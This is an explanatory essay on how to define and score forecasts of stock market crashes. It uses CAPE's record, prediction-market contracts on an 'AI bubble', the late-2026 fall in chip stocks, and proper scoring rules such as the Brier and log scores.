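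Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw found in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* that the explained share grows roughly in proportion to the horizon even when nothing is predictable, so the steady improvement from one year to five and ten does not confirm predictability. The estimates at different horizons also rely on nearly the same evidence. With a ratio that changes as slowly as the dividend yield, the one-year and five-year estimates have a correlation of 94 percent.

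Cochrane (2006), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, defends return predictability with evidence from dividends. When prices are high relative to dividends, either dividends must later grow faster than usual or later returns must be lower. So if valuation did not predict returns, it would have to predict dividend growth, but in the US data it doesn't. Cochrane estimated that if returns were unpredictable, chance would produce return predictability as strong as in the real data about 20 percent of the time, so that result alone is weak evidence. But chance would produce such a complete lack of dividend predictability only 1 to 2 percent of the time.

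Critics had also found that valuation ratios forecast returns badly when researchers used only the data available at the time of each forecast. Cochrane showed that this would happen even if changes in expected returns caused all the variation in dividend yields, because a forecaster with only a few decades of data can't estimate the relationship between yields and later returns accurately enough to use it.

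This is a good defense of the idea that high prices lead to lower returns on average, but that relationship can be real and still be of little use for forecasting the next decade, which is most of what matters for scoring forecasts. The argument also relies on dividends, which have become a less complete measure of what companies pay their shareholders because many now buy back their own shares instead.

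### CAPE's record since 2015

Two ten-year forecasts from 2015 can now be checked. In January 2015, CAPE was 25, and Siegel's equation gave a return of 2.2 percent a year after inflation. That July, Tully (2015) reported that the investment firm Research Affiliates expected gains of less than 1 percent a year after inflation. Investors in the S&P 500 earned about 10 percent a year over both periods.

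The forecasts share nine and a half years, so their misses count as one large failure. If luck moves yearly returns by 17 points, a ten-year forecast from CAPE should typically miss by a little over 4 points a year, and this one missed by almost 8. A miss that large can happen by chance, but someone who stayed out of the market because of the forecast gave up a gain of about 160 percent after inflation.

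Siegel had argued in 2016 that such forecasts were too pessimistic. Accounting rules introduced since the 1990s make companies report a loss when their assets fall in value, but do not let them report a gain when those assets recover. These rules lowered reported earnings in the 2008 crisis, which raised CAPE for the next ten years. He also noted that companies pay out a smaller share of their earnings as dividends than they used to. Earnings per share therefore grow faster, and a ten-year average lags further behind current earnings. Correcting for the change in dividends raised the January 2015 forecast only from 2.2 to 2.8 percent.

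These objections explain only part of the high ratio. The crisis earnings had dropped out of the ten-year average by 2019, but CAPE stayed near 30. Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) calls most of the reasons for a higher ratio temporary, and adds that if high ratios persist, low returns will too. CAPE had passed 32 in the fall of 2017, and at that level Siegel's equation predicts a return of 0.4 percent a year through the fall of 2027. For that forecast to come true, the S&P 500 would have to fall by then to roughly half its level at the end of 2025.

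Researchers still disagree about whether to trust CAPE. *Valuation Measure of the Stock Market using Stochastic Volatility and Stock Earnings* (2025) puts the ratio's long-term median at 17, argues that lower dividends and more buybacks have made it less important, and proposes a replacement. *This Famous Method of Valuing Stocks Is Pointing Toward Some Rough Years* (November 2025) takes the ratio as a clear signal of "paltry stock returns in coming years". CAPE was then about 40, and at that level Siegel's equation predicts a loss of 1.4 percent a year after inflation. That forecast runs to November 2035, so a crash in 2026 or 2027 would neither confirm nor refute it.

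### What a deadline tests

A crash forecast without a horizon cannot fail, because a crash will eventually come in any market where the hazard stays above zero. Admirers of Greenspan's 1996 speech can cite either October 2002 or March 2009 as confirmation. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary at the time, had advised Greenspan not to talk publicly about stock prices. According to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*, Rubin thought people would realize that Greenspan knew no more than anyone else. But they could find that out only if he made a forecast that might turn out wrong.

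A forecast with a short deadline can fail, but whether it does depends mostly on timing and luck. Suppose a forecaster predicts below-normal returns because she believes the market is as overpriced as in Shiller's example, where overpricing lowers returns by about 2.6 percentage points a year for ten years. If the market is fairly priced, she still has a 50 percent chance of looking right at any horizon. If it is as overpriced as she believes, and luck again moves yearly returns by 17 points, her chance of looking right is 56 percent after one year and 69 percent after ten. The one-year result therefore hardly distinguishes a good judge of value from a bad one, and even after ten years, a good judge has almost a one in three chance of looking wrong.

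## Writing a crash forecast that can be settled

AI stocks dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, and commentators with access to the same prices disagreed about whether the AI bubble had burst. The forecast "the AI bubble will burst by the end of 2026" doesn't specify which prices have to fall, how far, or for how long. To make it checkable, someone has to set the conditions for judging whether it came true, called resolution criteria, before anyone knows the outcome.

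### How the wording changes the odds

Suppose an index of chip stocks is at its all-time high and moves at random, with no trend and a volatility of 35 percent, meaning that its yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 35 percent. The chance that it will be at least a fraction d below today's level at some moment in the next T years is

P = 2 × Φ(ln(1 − d)/(σ√T))

where σ is the volatility and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. For a 40 percent fall within a year, ln(0.6)/0.35 is −1.46, Φ(−1.46) is 0.072, and P is 14 percent. The formula multiplies by 2 because a price that has reached the line is equally likely to end the year above or below it. Each row of this table changes one thing about the question.

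| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 40% below today's level at any moment within a year | 14% |
| The whole stock market instead (volatility 20%) | 1% |
| One volatile stock instead (volatility 50%) | 31% |
| A fall of 30% | 31% |
| A fall of 50% | 5% |
| Measured from the highest price reached by then | 29% |
| Measured from an old peak, with the index already 15% below it | 32% |
| Only closing prices count | 13% |
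| Only the price on the last day counts | 7% |
| The index must also be below the line three months after first reaching it | 5% |
| Six months instead of a year | 4% |
| Two years instead of one | 30% |

Real prices have trends, sudden jumps and turbulent periods, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much each choice matters. But with a volatility of 20 percent, the model gives a 14 percent chance that an index falls 40 percent from some peak within two years, which matches the rate Greenwood and colleagues found for US industries in ordinary times.

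The choice of asset makes the biggest difference. On December 4, 2026, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows large chip companies, fell 6.4 percent, while shares in the AI company Anthropic, which had gone public two weeks earlier, rose more than 4 percent to a record (每日经济新闻, *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！*, 2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent even though more of its stocks rose than fell (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). A forecast that "AI stocks" would fall could have been scored as right using the chip index or wrong using Anthropic.

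The starting point for measuring a fall can matter as much as its size. In late November, the economist Baker (2026) wrote in *The AI Bubble* that Nvidia's shares had fallen 33 percent since the start of the year. A day earlier, Mackintosh (2026), in the Wall Street Journal column *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, had put the fall at 48 percent from the stock's high, based on the same closing price.

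Counting intraday prices makes little difference on average, but it can decide a close case, and so can the source of the prices. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), but the ticker above Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) showed 7,291.60. In October, news reports disagreed about how many days in a row chip stocks had fallen, according to Holloway's *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%* (2026).

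If a question needs only one close below the line, a fall that reverses the next morning counts as a crash. Prices can reverse that quickly. Nvidia's shares had a historic rally on November 23 and fell again the next day, which led Watkins (2026), in *Bull trap?*, to ask whether the rally had been a trap for buyers. Requiring the fall to last longer keeps brief panics from counting, but it makes the question much less likely to resolve yes and delays the answer by months.

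If a forecast question requires a crash to have a particular cause, the answer depends on someone's judgment. Suppose a 40 percent fall has a 14 percent chance, and judges would blame AI for it 60 percent of the time. The probability that the question resolves yes is then only about 8 percent, and the forecaster has to predict the judges as well as the market. Replacing the cause with a comparison is often better. Between October 6 and October 19, the chip index fell 14.4 percent and the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). A question could require chip stocks to do at least 25 percentage points worse than the S&P 500, which would exclude most general market crashes without anyone having to decide why chip stocks fell.

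### Polymarket's contract

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price gives a rough probability. On November 19, 2025, the real-money market Polymarket opened *AI bubble burst by...?*, and traders had exchanged about $2.9 million on it by August 2026. For the contract to pay out, at least three of these six things have to happen:

- Nvidia closes 50 percent below its all-time high.
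- SOXX, a fund that holds chip stocks, closes 40 percent below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip is $1.00 or lower for five consecutive days.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista Networks or Super Micro closes 50 percent below its all-time high.

Under the rules, journalists' opinions don't decide the result, and reports of a downturn alone can't trigger an early payout. Requiring three conditions also keeps one company's troubles from deciding the result, but the conditions are far from independent. If Nvidia's price halved, SOXX would fall too because it owns Nvidia, and so would probably at least one of the suppliers. Bankruptcies and takeovers of companies this size are rare, so a "yes" would most likely come from all three share-price conditions being met together.

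One of those conditions was arguably met from the start. When the contract opened, shares in the server maker Super Micro were already below half of their March 2024 high. The wording "is down 50%" would include that fall, but the rules also describe the six conditions as "events" that must have "occurred", which could require a new fall. If the earlier fall counts, only two more conditions are needed.

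The time limit is also unclear. The three events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean in the last 90 days before the deadline, starting on October 2, 2026, or within 90 days of each other. Traders who read the rules differently are betting on different questions, so the price partly reflects how they expect Polymarket to interpret the wording.

The contract also uses the name "iShares PHLX Semiconductor ETF" for SOXX, but the fund stopped tracking the PHLX index in 2021 and now tracks a different index of chip stocks. Its losses can therefore differ somewhat from those of the PHLX index, which newspapers quote.

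Traders put the chance of a burst by the end of 2026 at 12 percent in August. On October 10 it was 6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). One would expect the price to fall as the deadline approaches without a burst. Versions of the contract with deadlines in December 2025 and March 2026 had already dropped to zero.

### Questions that rely on the press

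Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, have tried other definitions. The question *AI bubble pops in 2026?* can resolve "yes" in two ways. One is a sustained fall of at least 20 percent in the "Magnificent Seven", which are Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla. The other is a fall of at least 15 percent in the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, if major financial media explicitly attribute it to an AI bubble bursting. In March 2026 traders put the probability at 25 percent. One trader argued that this was too low because the press would blame almost any large fall in technology stocks on AI.

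Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires at least three major outlets to use a term such as "AI crash". It also requires either a fall of at least 30 percent in three AI companies, lasting three months, or two consecutive quarters of falling venture funding and valuations. A trader worried that journalists might declare the bubble popped after a brief shock, such as the January 2025 fall in Nvidia's shares caused by a cheap model from China's DeepSeek. The three-month requirement was intended to exclude such shocks, but traders had to ask what it meant.

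Press criteria have an advantage over a price threshold because people who argue about bubbles usually care about more than price, and journalists can also weigh canceled data centers, bankruptcies and lost confidence. But editors choose headlines for their readers, a columnist may put the key phrase in a question, and the forecast question's creator has to decide what counts as an "equivalent term" in hard cases. Two honest judges could therefore read the same newspapers and settle the forecast differently.

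To avoid this problem, the creator of Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* based the outcome only on prices. The answer is "yes" if MAGS, a fund that holds the Magnificent Seven, falls at least 35 percent within ten trading days. The same rule applies to a series of deadlines, so the market's probabilities show how much the horizon matters. In the spring of 2026, they were 4 percent for the end of June 2026, 20 percent for the end of that year, and 43 percent for March 2028.

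This rule is precise, but it leaves out most crashes. The Nasdaq Composite's worst ten-day fall in 2000 was 27 percent, between March 31 and April 14, but the index eventually lost 78 percent from its peak. A trader objected that a bubble could easily burst "a little too slowly" to count, and suggested instead counting a 40 percent fall from any peak if less than half of it was recovered within a year. The creator replied that the question was about a sudden drop, not the whole life of a bubble. A sudden drop is a reasonable thing to forecast, but the question's title is broader.

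The question's creator first set the threshold at 20 percent, then raised it to 35 percent after traders complained. Only one person held a position at the time, and the change didn't hurt them. With more traders, it would have been fairer to cancel the question and open a new one, because forecasters can't be held to criteria that changed after they made their forecasts.

### A bet on revenue

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered to bet that the AI market would crash. Ellen first proposed odds of 7 to 1 without defining a crash. Potential opponents asked whether a general stock market crash would count, and one pointed out that the odds made no sense without a threshold. Ellen had guessed a 40 percent chance of a crash that year, but expected to lower the figure once there were specific measures of a crash.

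Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, accepted the offer, and the two negotiated criteria. Ellen wanted to measure investment in AI companies. Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move. They considered venture capital deals, the share of AI companies among new startups, and Anthropic's valuation. Ellen worried that a private company's managers would avoid selling shares at a lower price unless they had to, much as homeowners do in a downturn.

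They settled on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and Nvidia's revenue from data centers. If at least two of the three fell below set levels by the end of 2026, Abramovitch would pay $25,000. Otherwise Ellen would pay $5,000. The bet breaks even for both sides if the chance of a crash is 5,000/30,000, or one in six. Ellen thought it was about one in four, which made the bet worth an average gain of $2,500:

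0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Abramovitch put the probability of a crash at 4 percent, which made the expected gain from betting against one $3,800. Ellen later lowered their own estimate to about 12.5 percent, which gave Ellen's side of the bet an expected loss of $1,250.

The criteria were easy to check, but they didn't fit Ellen's view of how a crash would happen. Ellen thought investment would probably collapse while most customers kept their subscriptions. In that case, AI companies could lose most of their market value and Ellen would still lose the bet.

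Revenue also grew so fast that the fixed levels soon became irrelevant. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and at least another $3.3 billion by the end of February 2026, which was already more than the bet required for the whole of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its levels for both years. Only Nvidia's revenue could still fall short, and Ellen needed two of the three companies to do so. With about ten months to go, no crash could have changed the result, and Abramovitch asked for payment.

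AI stocks fell sharply that autumn, but this doesn't make the settlement unfair, because both had agreed to bet on revenue, and revenue held up. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, while its shares lost 26 percent in the month up to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Abramovitch was right about the companies' sales, but the bet provides very little evidence about whether either bettor could forecast share prices.

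### The fall of October to December 2026

Nvidia reached an all-time high of $243.37 in early October, and the chip index closed at 13,217.82 on October 6. The index then lost 15.7 percent over eight straight trading days of declines. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) called November 5 a wipeout for stocks tied to building AI data centers.

In the worst week, which ended on November 20, the Nasdaq Composite fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and Nvidia fell 23 percent (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Prices then partly recovered. The chip index was back above 10,000 on December 3, but it fell 6.4 percent the next day.

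| | Peak | Latest level | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | October record | 24,186.78 (December 4) | about 12% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 13,217.82 (October 6 close) | about 9,400 (December 4) | about 29% |
| Nvidia | $243.37 (early October) | about $139 (early December) | 43% |

The figure for Nvidia comes from *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026). The shares fell 7.8 percent on December 4, and if the 43 percent doesn't include that fall, they ended the day about 47 percent below their all-time high.

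On November 20, Nvidia was 48 percent below its high, so another fall of about 4 percent would have met the first of Polymarket's conditions. The stock fell almost twice that much on December 4 alone. The contract also doesn't specify whether the all-time high is an intraday price or a closing price, which matters when a result is this near the threshold. Half of the intraday high of $243.37 is $121.69. If the highest closing price was 2 percent lower, the threshold would be about $119.

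### Had the bubble burst?

Baker wrote on November 23 that the AI bubble was deflating fast and that there was "still much more to go", though AI stocks might partly recover. Another economist, Paul Krugman, titled a post "Pop! Goes the Bubble". Neither gave a price or a date at which the claim could be judged wrong.

In the most concrete comparison, Mackintosh took seven technology companies that existed in the dot-com era and measured how far each had fallen from its high by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026. Intel was down 60 percent in 2000 and 64 percent in 2026, and Nvidia was down 62 percent and 48 percent. The average loss for the seven was 52 percent in 2000 and 51 percent in 2026. He wrote that it would be hard, from these figures alone, to call one decline a burst bubble and not the other.

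A broader index makes the two episodes look much less alike. By the end of 2000, the Nasdaq Composite had lost 51 percent from its March peak. The Nasdaq 100 was only 18 percent lower on November 20, 2026 than on October 9. The seven companies mostly make chips and other hardware, where the 2026 fall was concentrated, and the group excludes Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which fell less. Mackintosh also noted that the dot-com bust led to a recession and a second deep sell-off in 2001, which nobody could yet rule out or confirm for 2026.

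Those who thought the fall was only a panic pointed to earnings. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, and Croucher cites the European Central Bank's view that the earnings of the large cloud companies had broadly kept pace with expectations. The technology analyst Dan Ives called the fall a "panic driven sell-off". But good earnings don't show that October's prices were right, because those prices already included the growth that buyers expected. The same European Central Bank report warned that the companies' spending on AI had exceeded the cash their businesses brought in.

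The causes were also hard to separate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a board investigation and returned on November 23. US regulators were reportedly looking into the company's accounting, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). Investors also faced rising interest rates and voters' opposition to data centers. On December 4, they learned that Nvidia would probably delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported. The first concerns one company and the second concerns demand for AI, and nobody can say how much of Nvidia's losses that day came from each.

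### Which definitions were met

| Definition | What had happened | Met by December 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index down 40% | Down about 29% on December 4 | Not at that day's close |
| Nvidia down 50% | Down 48% on November 20 | No |
| Polymarket: three of six conditions | At most two were true on December 4 | Not at that day's prices |
| Manifold: MAGS down 35% in ten trading days | Nasdaq's worst week was −10% | No |
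| Manifold: Nasdaq 100 down 15%, blamed on an AI bubble | Down 18% in six weeks, and the press debated the cause | Price yes, cause disputed |
| Manifold: lasting fall, and three outlets call it a burst or crash | Nvidia was at a record in early October | Undecided; runs to the end of 2027 |
| Ellen and Abramovitch: two of three revenue lines | Revenue far above the lines | No |

Polymarket's contract needed three conditions to be met. On December 4, Nvidia and the chip index were above their thresholds, OpenAI and Anthropic were not bankrupt, and nobody had bought OpenAI, so at most two conditions could have been met, the H100 rental price and the five suppliers. The chip index had probably been lower on November 20, when the Nasdaq 100 was 6 percent below its December 4 level. Even if the index fell below its threshold that day and Super Micro counts, the contract still needed a third condition.

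The Manifold question about 2026 is the hardest to settle. It lists The Wall Street Journal among the media that can attribute a fall to a bursting bubble, and the newspaper ran a column with those words in the headline, but as a question. The rule also includes the phrase "any consecutive 3-month period", which could mean that the fall has to happen within three months or last for three months. On the first reading, the price condition was met in November, but on the second, a fall that began in October could not meet it before the question closed at the end of the year.

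A forecaster who predicted in January 2026 that the AI bubble would burst that year could therefore claim success under one reading of one of these definitions. Under most of the others, the forecast was failing with less than four weeks left in the year, by two percentage points in Nvidia's case.

### A model question

This version uses the chip index because semiconductors met the definition of a run-up in December 2025. Its 40 percent threshold and deadline match those used to calculate the base rate for such run-ups.

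> Will the PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX) close at least 40 percent below its peak on any trading day from December 7, 2026 to December 31, 2027? The peak is the highest official close from January 2, 2026 up to that day, including any new high after this question opens. A close meets the condition if it is 0.6 times the peak or less, without rounding. Only the official closing values that Nasdaq publishes count, and if Nasdaq corrects a value within seven days, the corrected value is used. The answer is "yes" as soon as one close meets the condition, even if the index recovers the next day, and "no" if none has by the end of December 31, 2027. The cause of the fall and how the press describes it do not matter, so a fall because of a war counts as much as one because of disappointment with AI. If Nasdaq changes the companies in the index, its published values still count. If Nasdaq stops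 publishing the index, the closing price of the SOXX fund replaces it, adjusted for share splits and scaled to equal the index on the last day both were available. Nobody may change these rules after the first forecast.

If the October 6 close was the peak, the crash threshold is 7,930.69. The index was at about 9,400 on December 4, so it would have to fall only another 16 percent to reach it. In the random model from the start of this section, the chance of that is about 60 percent, so a forecaster who answers "probably yes" in December 2026 is mostly reporting that chip stocks have already fallen a long way. A question about a new crash of the same size can use the December 4 close in place of the peak, which lowers the chance in the model to about 15 percent.

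Someone who believes, as Ellen did, that the AI business itself will falter needs a separate question about revenue, such as "Will Nvidia report data center revenue for any fiscal quarter ending by December 31, 2027 that is at least 30 percent below its highest earlier quarter?" Because the threshold rises with each record quarter, fast growth in the first few months can't settle the question early.

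## Scoring probabilities, directional calls and crash dates

The model question about the chip index will end in a "yes" or a "no", but neither outcome will make an answer of "35 percent" simply right or wrong. Scoring that answer takes a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Under some of the obvious formulas, forecasters can expect a better score by stating a probability they don't believe.

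### Why counting hits fails

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of calls that came true. To apply it to probabilities, a scorer can count anything above 50 percent as a call of "crash" and anything below as "no crash". Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance of a crash this year:

expected hits from saying "crash" = 0.30

expected hits from saying "no crash" = 0.70

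A forecaster scored by hit rate does best to say "no crash" whenever she thinks the chance of a crash is below 50 percent. She expects the same hit rate whether she states 30, 10 or 0 percent, so she has no reason to report the risk she sees. The chance is below 50 percent in almost any single year, so nearly every sensible forecaster would make the same call.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, and strictly proper if misstating them always worsens it. The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, so forecasters can understate a 30 percent risk without worsening their expected score. From here on, "proper" means strictly proper.

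Scoring by the plain gap between the probability and the outcome is even worse, because it rewards a forecaster who believes the chance of a crash is 30 percent for saying it is zero. If she says 30 percent, the gap is 0.7 with a crash and 0.3 without one, so her expected gap is 0.42. If she says 0 percent, her expected gap falls to 0.30.

### The Brier score and the log score

Squaring the gap fixes the problem. Let p be the stated probability of a crash, and let o be 1 if the crash happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

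Brier score = average of (p − o)²

and lower is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term. The term before it is zero only if she states p = q, so she gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Gneiting and Raftery use the original version, which also adds the squared gap for "no crash", so their scores are twice as large. This matters when comparing published figures.

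The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = ln p if there is a crash, ln(1 − p) if there is not

The logarithmic score is never above zero, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes the probability of a crash is q but states p expects a score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is greatest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q.

Under both the Brier score and the log score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but the two rules penalize overconfidence differently. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while a forecaster who gives a crash a 0 percent chance gets a log score of minus infinity if it happens.

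### Four forecasters over twenty years

Suppose a market crashes in two years out of twenty, and every January four people estimate the probability of a crash that year. A permanent bear says 90 percent every year. A base-rate forecaster says 10 percent every year. A selective forecaster says 40 percent in five years, which include both crashes, and 2 percent in the other fifteen. An optimist always says 0 percent.

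| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score per year (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bear | 10% | 0.73 | −2.08 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 90% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Selective forecaster | 90% | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Optimist | 90% | 0.10 | minus infinity |

The bear has the worst hit rate, but the other three tie because none of them ever puts the probability of a crash above 50 percent. If the scorer counts the selective forecaster's five warnings as calls of "crash", her hit rate drops to 85 percent, since three of the warnings were false alarms. That puts her below the optimist, even though she is the only one of the four who knew anything about which years were dangerous.

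The Brier score ranks the four forecasters sensibly, but the optimist is surprisingly close to the base-rate forecaster. When crashes are this rare, ruling them out every year scores only 0.01 worse than forecasting their exact frequency. Nobody could have known beforehand that the base rate over these twenty years would be 10 percent, and a forecaster who had said 20 percent every year would have tied with the optimist at 0.10.

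The log score separates those two completely, but it may be too harsh, because the optimist can never recover from the first crash, however good the later forecasts are. A scorer can soften this by counting every forecast below 1 percent as 1 percent, which would give the optimist a score of −0.47. A minor drawback is that forecasters then have no reason to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a smaller one.

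A score of 0.06 means little unless we know how easy the years were to forecast. In a period with no crashes, the optimist would get a perfect score, and the selective forecaster's 0.06 would be poor. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing forecasters who answered different questions. Meteorologists often report a skill score instead, which is the proportional improvement on a reference forecast. Compared with a forecast of 10 percent every year, the selective forecaster's error was a third lower (1 − 0.06/0.09). This ratio is easy to understand but generally isn't proper, even when the underlying score is. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the incentive to misstate one's probabilities becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but crash forecasters rarely make many independent forecasts.

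### Calls without probabilities

Most commentators never state a probability. For them, Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, offer a measure that a permanent bear can't exploit. They were studying investment managers who predict whether stocks will beat a riskless investment. Applied to crashes, it is

share of crashes called + share of crash-free years called

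A perfect forecaster gets 2, and a forecaster without skill gets 1. The permanent bear calls every crash and no crash-free year, so the total is 1 + 0. The optimist gets 0 + 1. Henriksson and Merton compare someone who always makes the same call to a stopped clock. The selective forecaster warned before both crashes and gave no warning in 15 of the 18 other years:

2/2 + 15/18 = 1.83

The measure works because it scores crashes and crash-free years separately, so it doesn't matter that crash-free years are more common. A total below 1 is also informative. A forecaster who is always wrong gets 0, and an investor who knew this could always be right by reversing each call.

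To check whether 1.83 could be luck, Henriksson and Merton count the ways the same number of warnings could have fallen. If the selective forecaster had picked her five years at random, the chance of including both crashes would have been

(5/20) × (4/19) = 5.3 percent

This calculation needs no assumptions about how market returns behave, beyond treating the years as independent.

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, start from the hit rate and subtract what chance would produce. If a share x of the calls are "crash" and a share y of the years have crashes, unrelated calls and outcomes would agree at a rate of

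xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

For the selective forecaster, x is 0.25 and y is 0.10, so she would expect a hit rate of 70 percent by luck, and she got 85 percent. The test divides the difference by its standard error. The result is roughly √N × r, where N is the number of calls and r is the correlation between calls and outcomes. Here r is 0.58, and the result is about 2.6. In a large sample, luck alone produces a result that high less than 1 percent of the time.

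The exact calculation for the same record gave 5.3 percent. The two results differ because the Pesaran and Timmermann test uses an approximation that is reliable only with many crashes as well as many years, and this record has two crashes. For crash calls, the exact count is the safer choice. The test also can't score the permanent bear or the optimist. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) note in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* that it is undefined for someone who always makes the same call, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

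Making calls more often doesn't solve the shortage of crashes. A commentator who says "down" every month of a two-year slump makes 24 calls, but they are nearly the same call about the same slump. Pesaran and Timmermann found that using tests which ignore this kind of persistence leads to findings of skill too often, and they proposed a test that corrects for it.

The sum of the two shares also ignores how rare the event is. A forecaster who calls ten out of ten ordinary bad years, with the same share of false alarms, also scores 1.83. *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts* (2024) raises the same objection to several related measures.

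### Putting a number on words

To compare a commentator with someone who states probabilities, a scorer has to turn the commentator's words into numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide the result. In June 2026, JPMorgan's analysts saw a high probability of a flash crash, which one reader might take as 30 percent and another as 80. If the selective forecaster had only said "a crash is likely" in her five flagged years, and a scorer read the other years as 2 percent, her score would still depend on the number the scorer chose for "likely".

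| "A crash is likely" means | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.060 |
| 60% | 0.070 |
| 75% | 0.091 |
| 90% | 0.123 |

Her warnings are the same in every row, but she does slightly worse than the base-rate forecaster at 75 percent and worse than even the optimist at 90 percent.

A fairer translation uses the forecaster's own record. Henriksson and Merton point out that an investor can combine a call with a prior estimate to get a probability. If π is the base rate, a the share of crashes the forecaster has called, and b the share of crash-free years in which she gave a false alarm, then after a warning

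chance of a crash = πa/(πa + (1 − π)b)

For the selective forecaster, this is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 3/18), or 40 percent. For the permanent bear, a and b are both 1, so the chance stays at the base rate of 10 percent. An investor who knows the bear's record should therefore ignore the warnings, however alarming. If a scorer treated them as a 10 percent forecast each year, the bear would get a respectable 0.09, but all of the information in that forecast would have come from the scorer.

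The same warning should imply a higher probability of a crash when the base rate is higher. After an industry run-up with a 53 percent crash rate, the formula gives an 87 percent probability of a crash if the selective forecaster issues a warning. But if her skill consists mainly of noticing run-ups, that estimate is too high because the base rate already accounts for the run-up.

This method also needs a record that predates the call. Using all twenty years to translate a warning from year six gives her credit for things that hadn't happened yet, and *a* can't be calculated before the first crash.

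Translating directional calls into probabilities cannot recover differences in the forecaster's confidence. The selective forecaster used the same words all five times, but she might privately have put the risk at 80 percent in the two crash years and at 10 percent in the three false alarms. Had she published those probabilities, her Brier score would have been 0.006 instead of 0.060.

### Scoring the date

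A forecast that a crash will come "in about four years" needs a different treatment from a yes-or-no question with one deadline. The forecaster can state a hazard for each year, the chance of a crash that year if none has happened yet. Each year then becomes a question of its own, and the log scores add up. For a crash in year four, a forecaster who always says h gets

3 × ln(1 − h) + ln h

| Hazard stated each year | Total after three years without a crash | Score for year four (crash) | Final total |
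|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.15 | −3.00 | −3.15 |
| 25% | −0.86 | −1.39 | −2.25 |
| 80% | −4.83 | −0.22 | −5.05 |

The forecaster who put the risk of a crash at 80 percent a year scores well behind the one who said 5 percent, and about the same as someone who said 0.65 percent. The crash did come, but the penalty for three years of false alarms far outweighs the credit for predicting it.

Each forecaster's total is the log of the chance they gave to a crash in exactly year four, because the yearly probabilities multiply. That chance was 10.5 percent for the forecaster who said 25 percent a year, 4.3 percent for the one who said 5 percent, and 0.6 percent for the one who said 80 percent. A bettor's money grows by the same kind of multiplication.

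The ranking depends on when the crash comes:

| Hazard stated each year | Crash in year 1 | Crash in year 2 | Crash in year 4 | Crash in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.00 | −3.05 | −3.15 | −3.46 |
| 25% | −1.39 | −1.67 | −2.25 | −3.98 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.83 | −5.05 | −14.71 |

Forecasting 80 percent a year scores well only if the crash comes almost immediately. A forecaster who raises the hazard at the right time can score better than any constant hazard would. For example, a forecast of 5, 5, 10 and then 60 percent scores −0.72 for a crash in year four. The scorer has to decide whether forecasters state all their hazards at the start or give a new one each January. Forecasters who update in year four have seen three more years of news than those who committed at the start, so a scorer shouldn't mix the two groups.

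The log score gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose two forecasters each predict the year of a crash within a five-year period, putting 90 percent on one year and 2.5 percent on each of the other four. The first favors year one and the second favors year three. If the crash comes in year four, both score ln 0.025, or −3.69, although the first missed by three years and the second by one.

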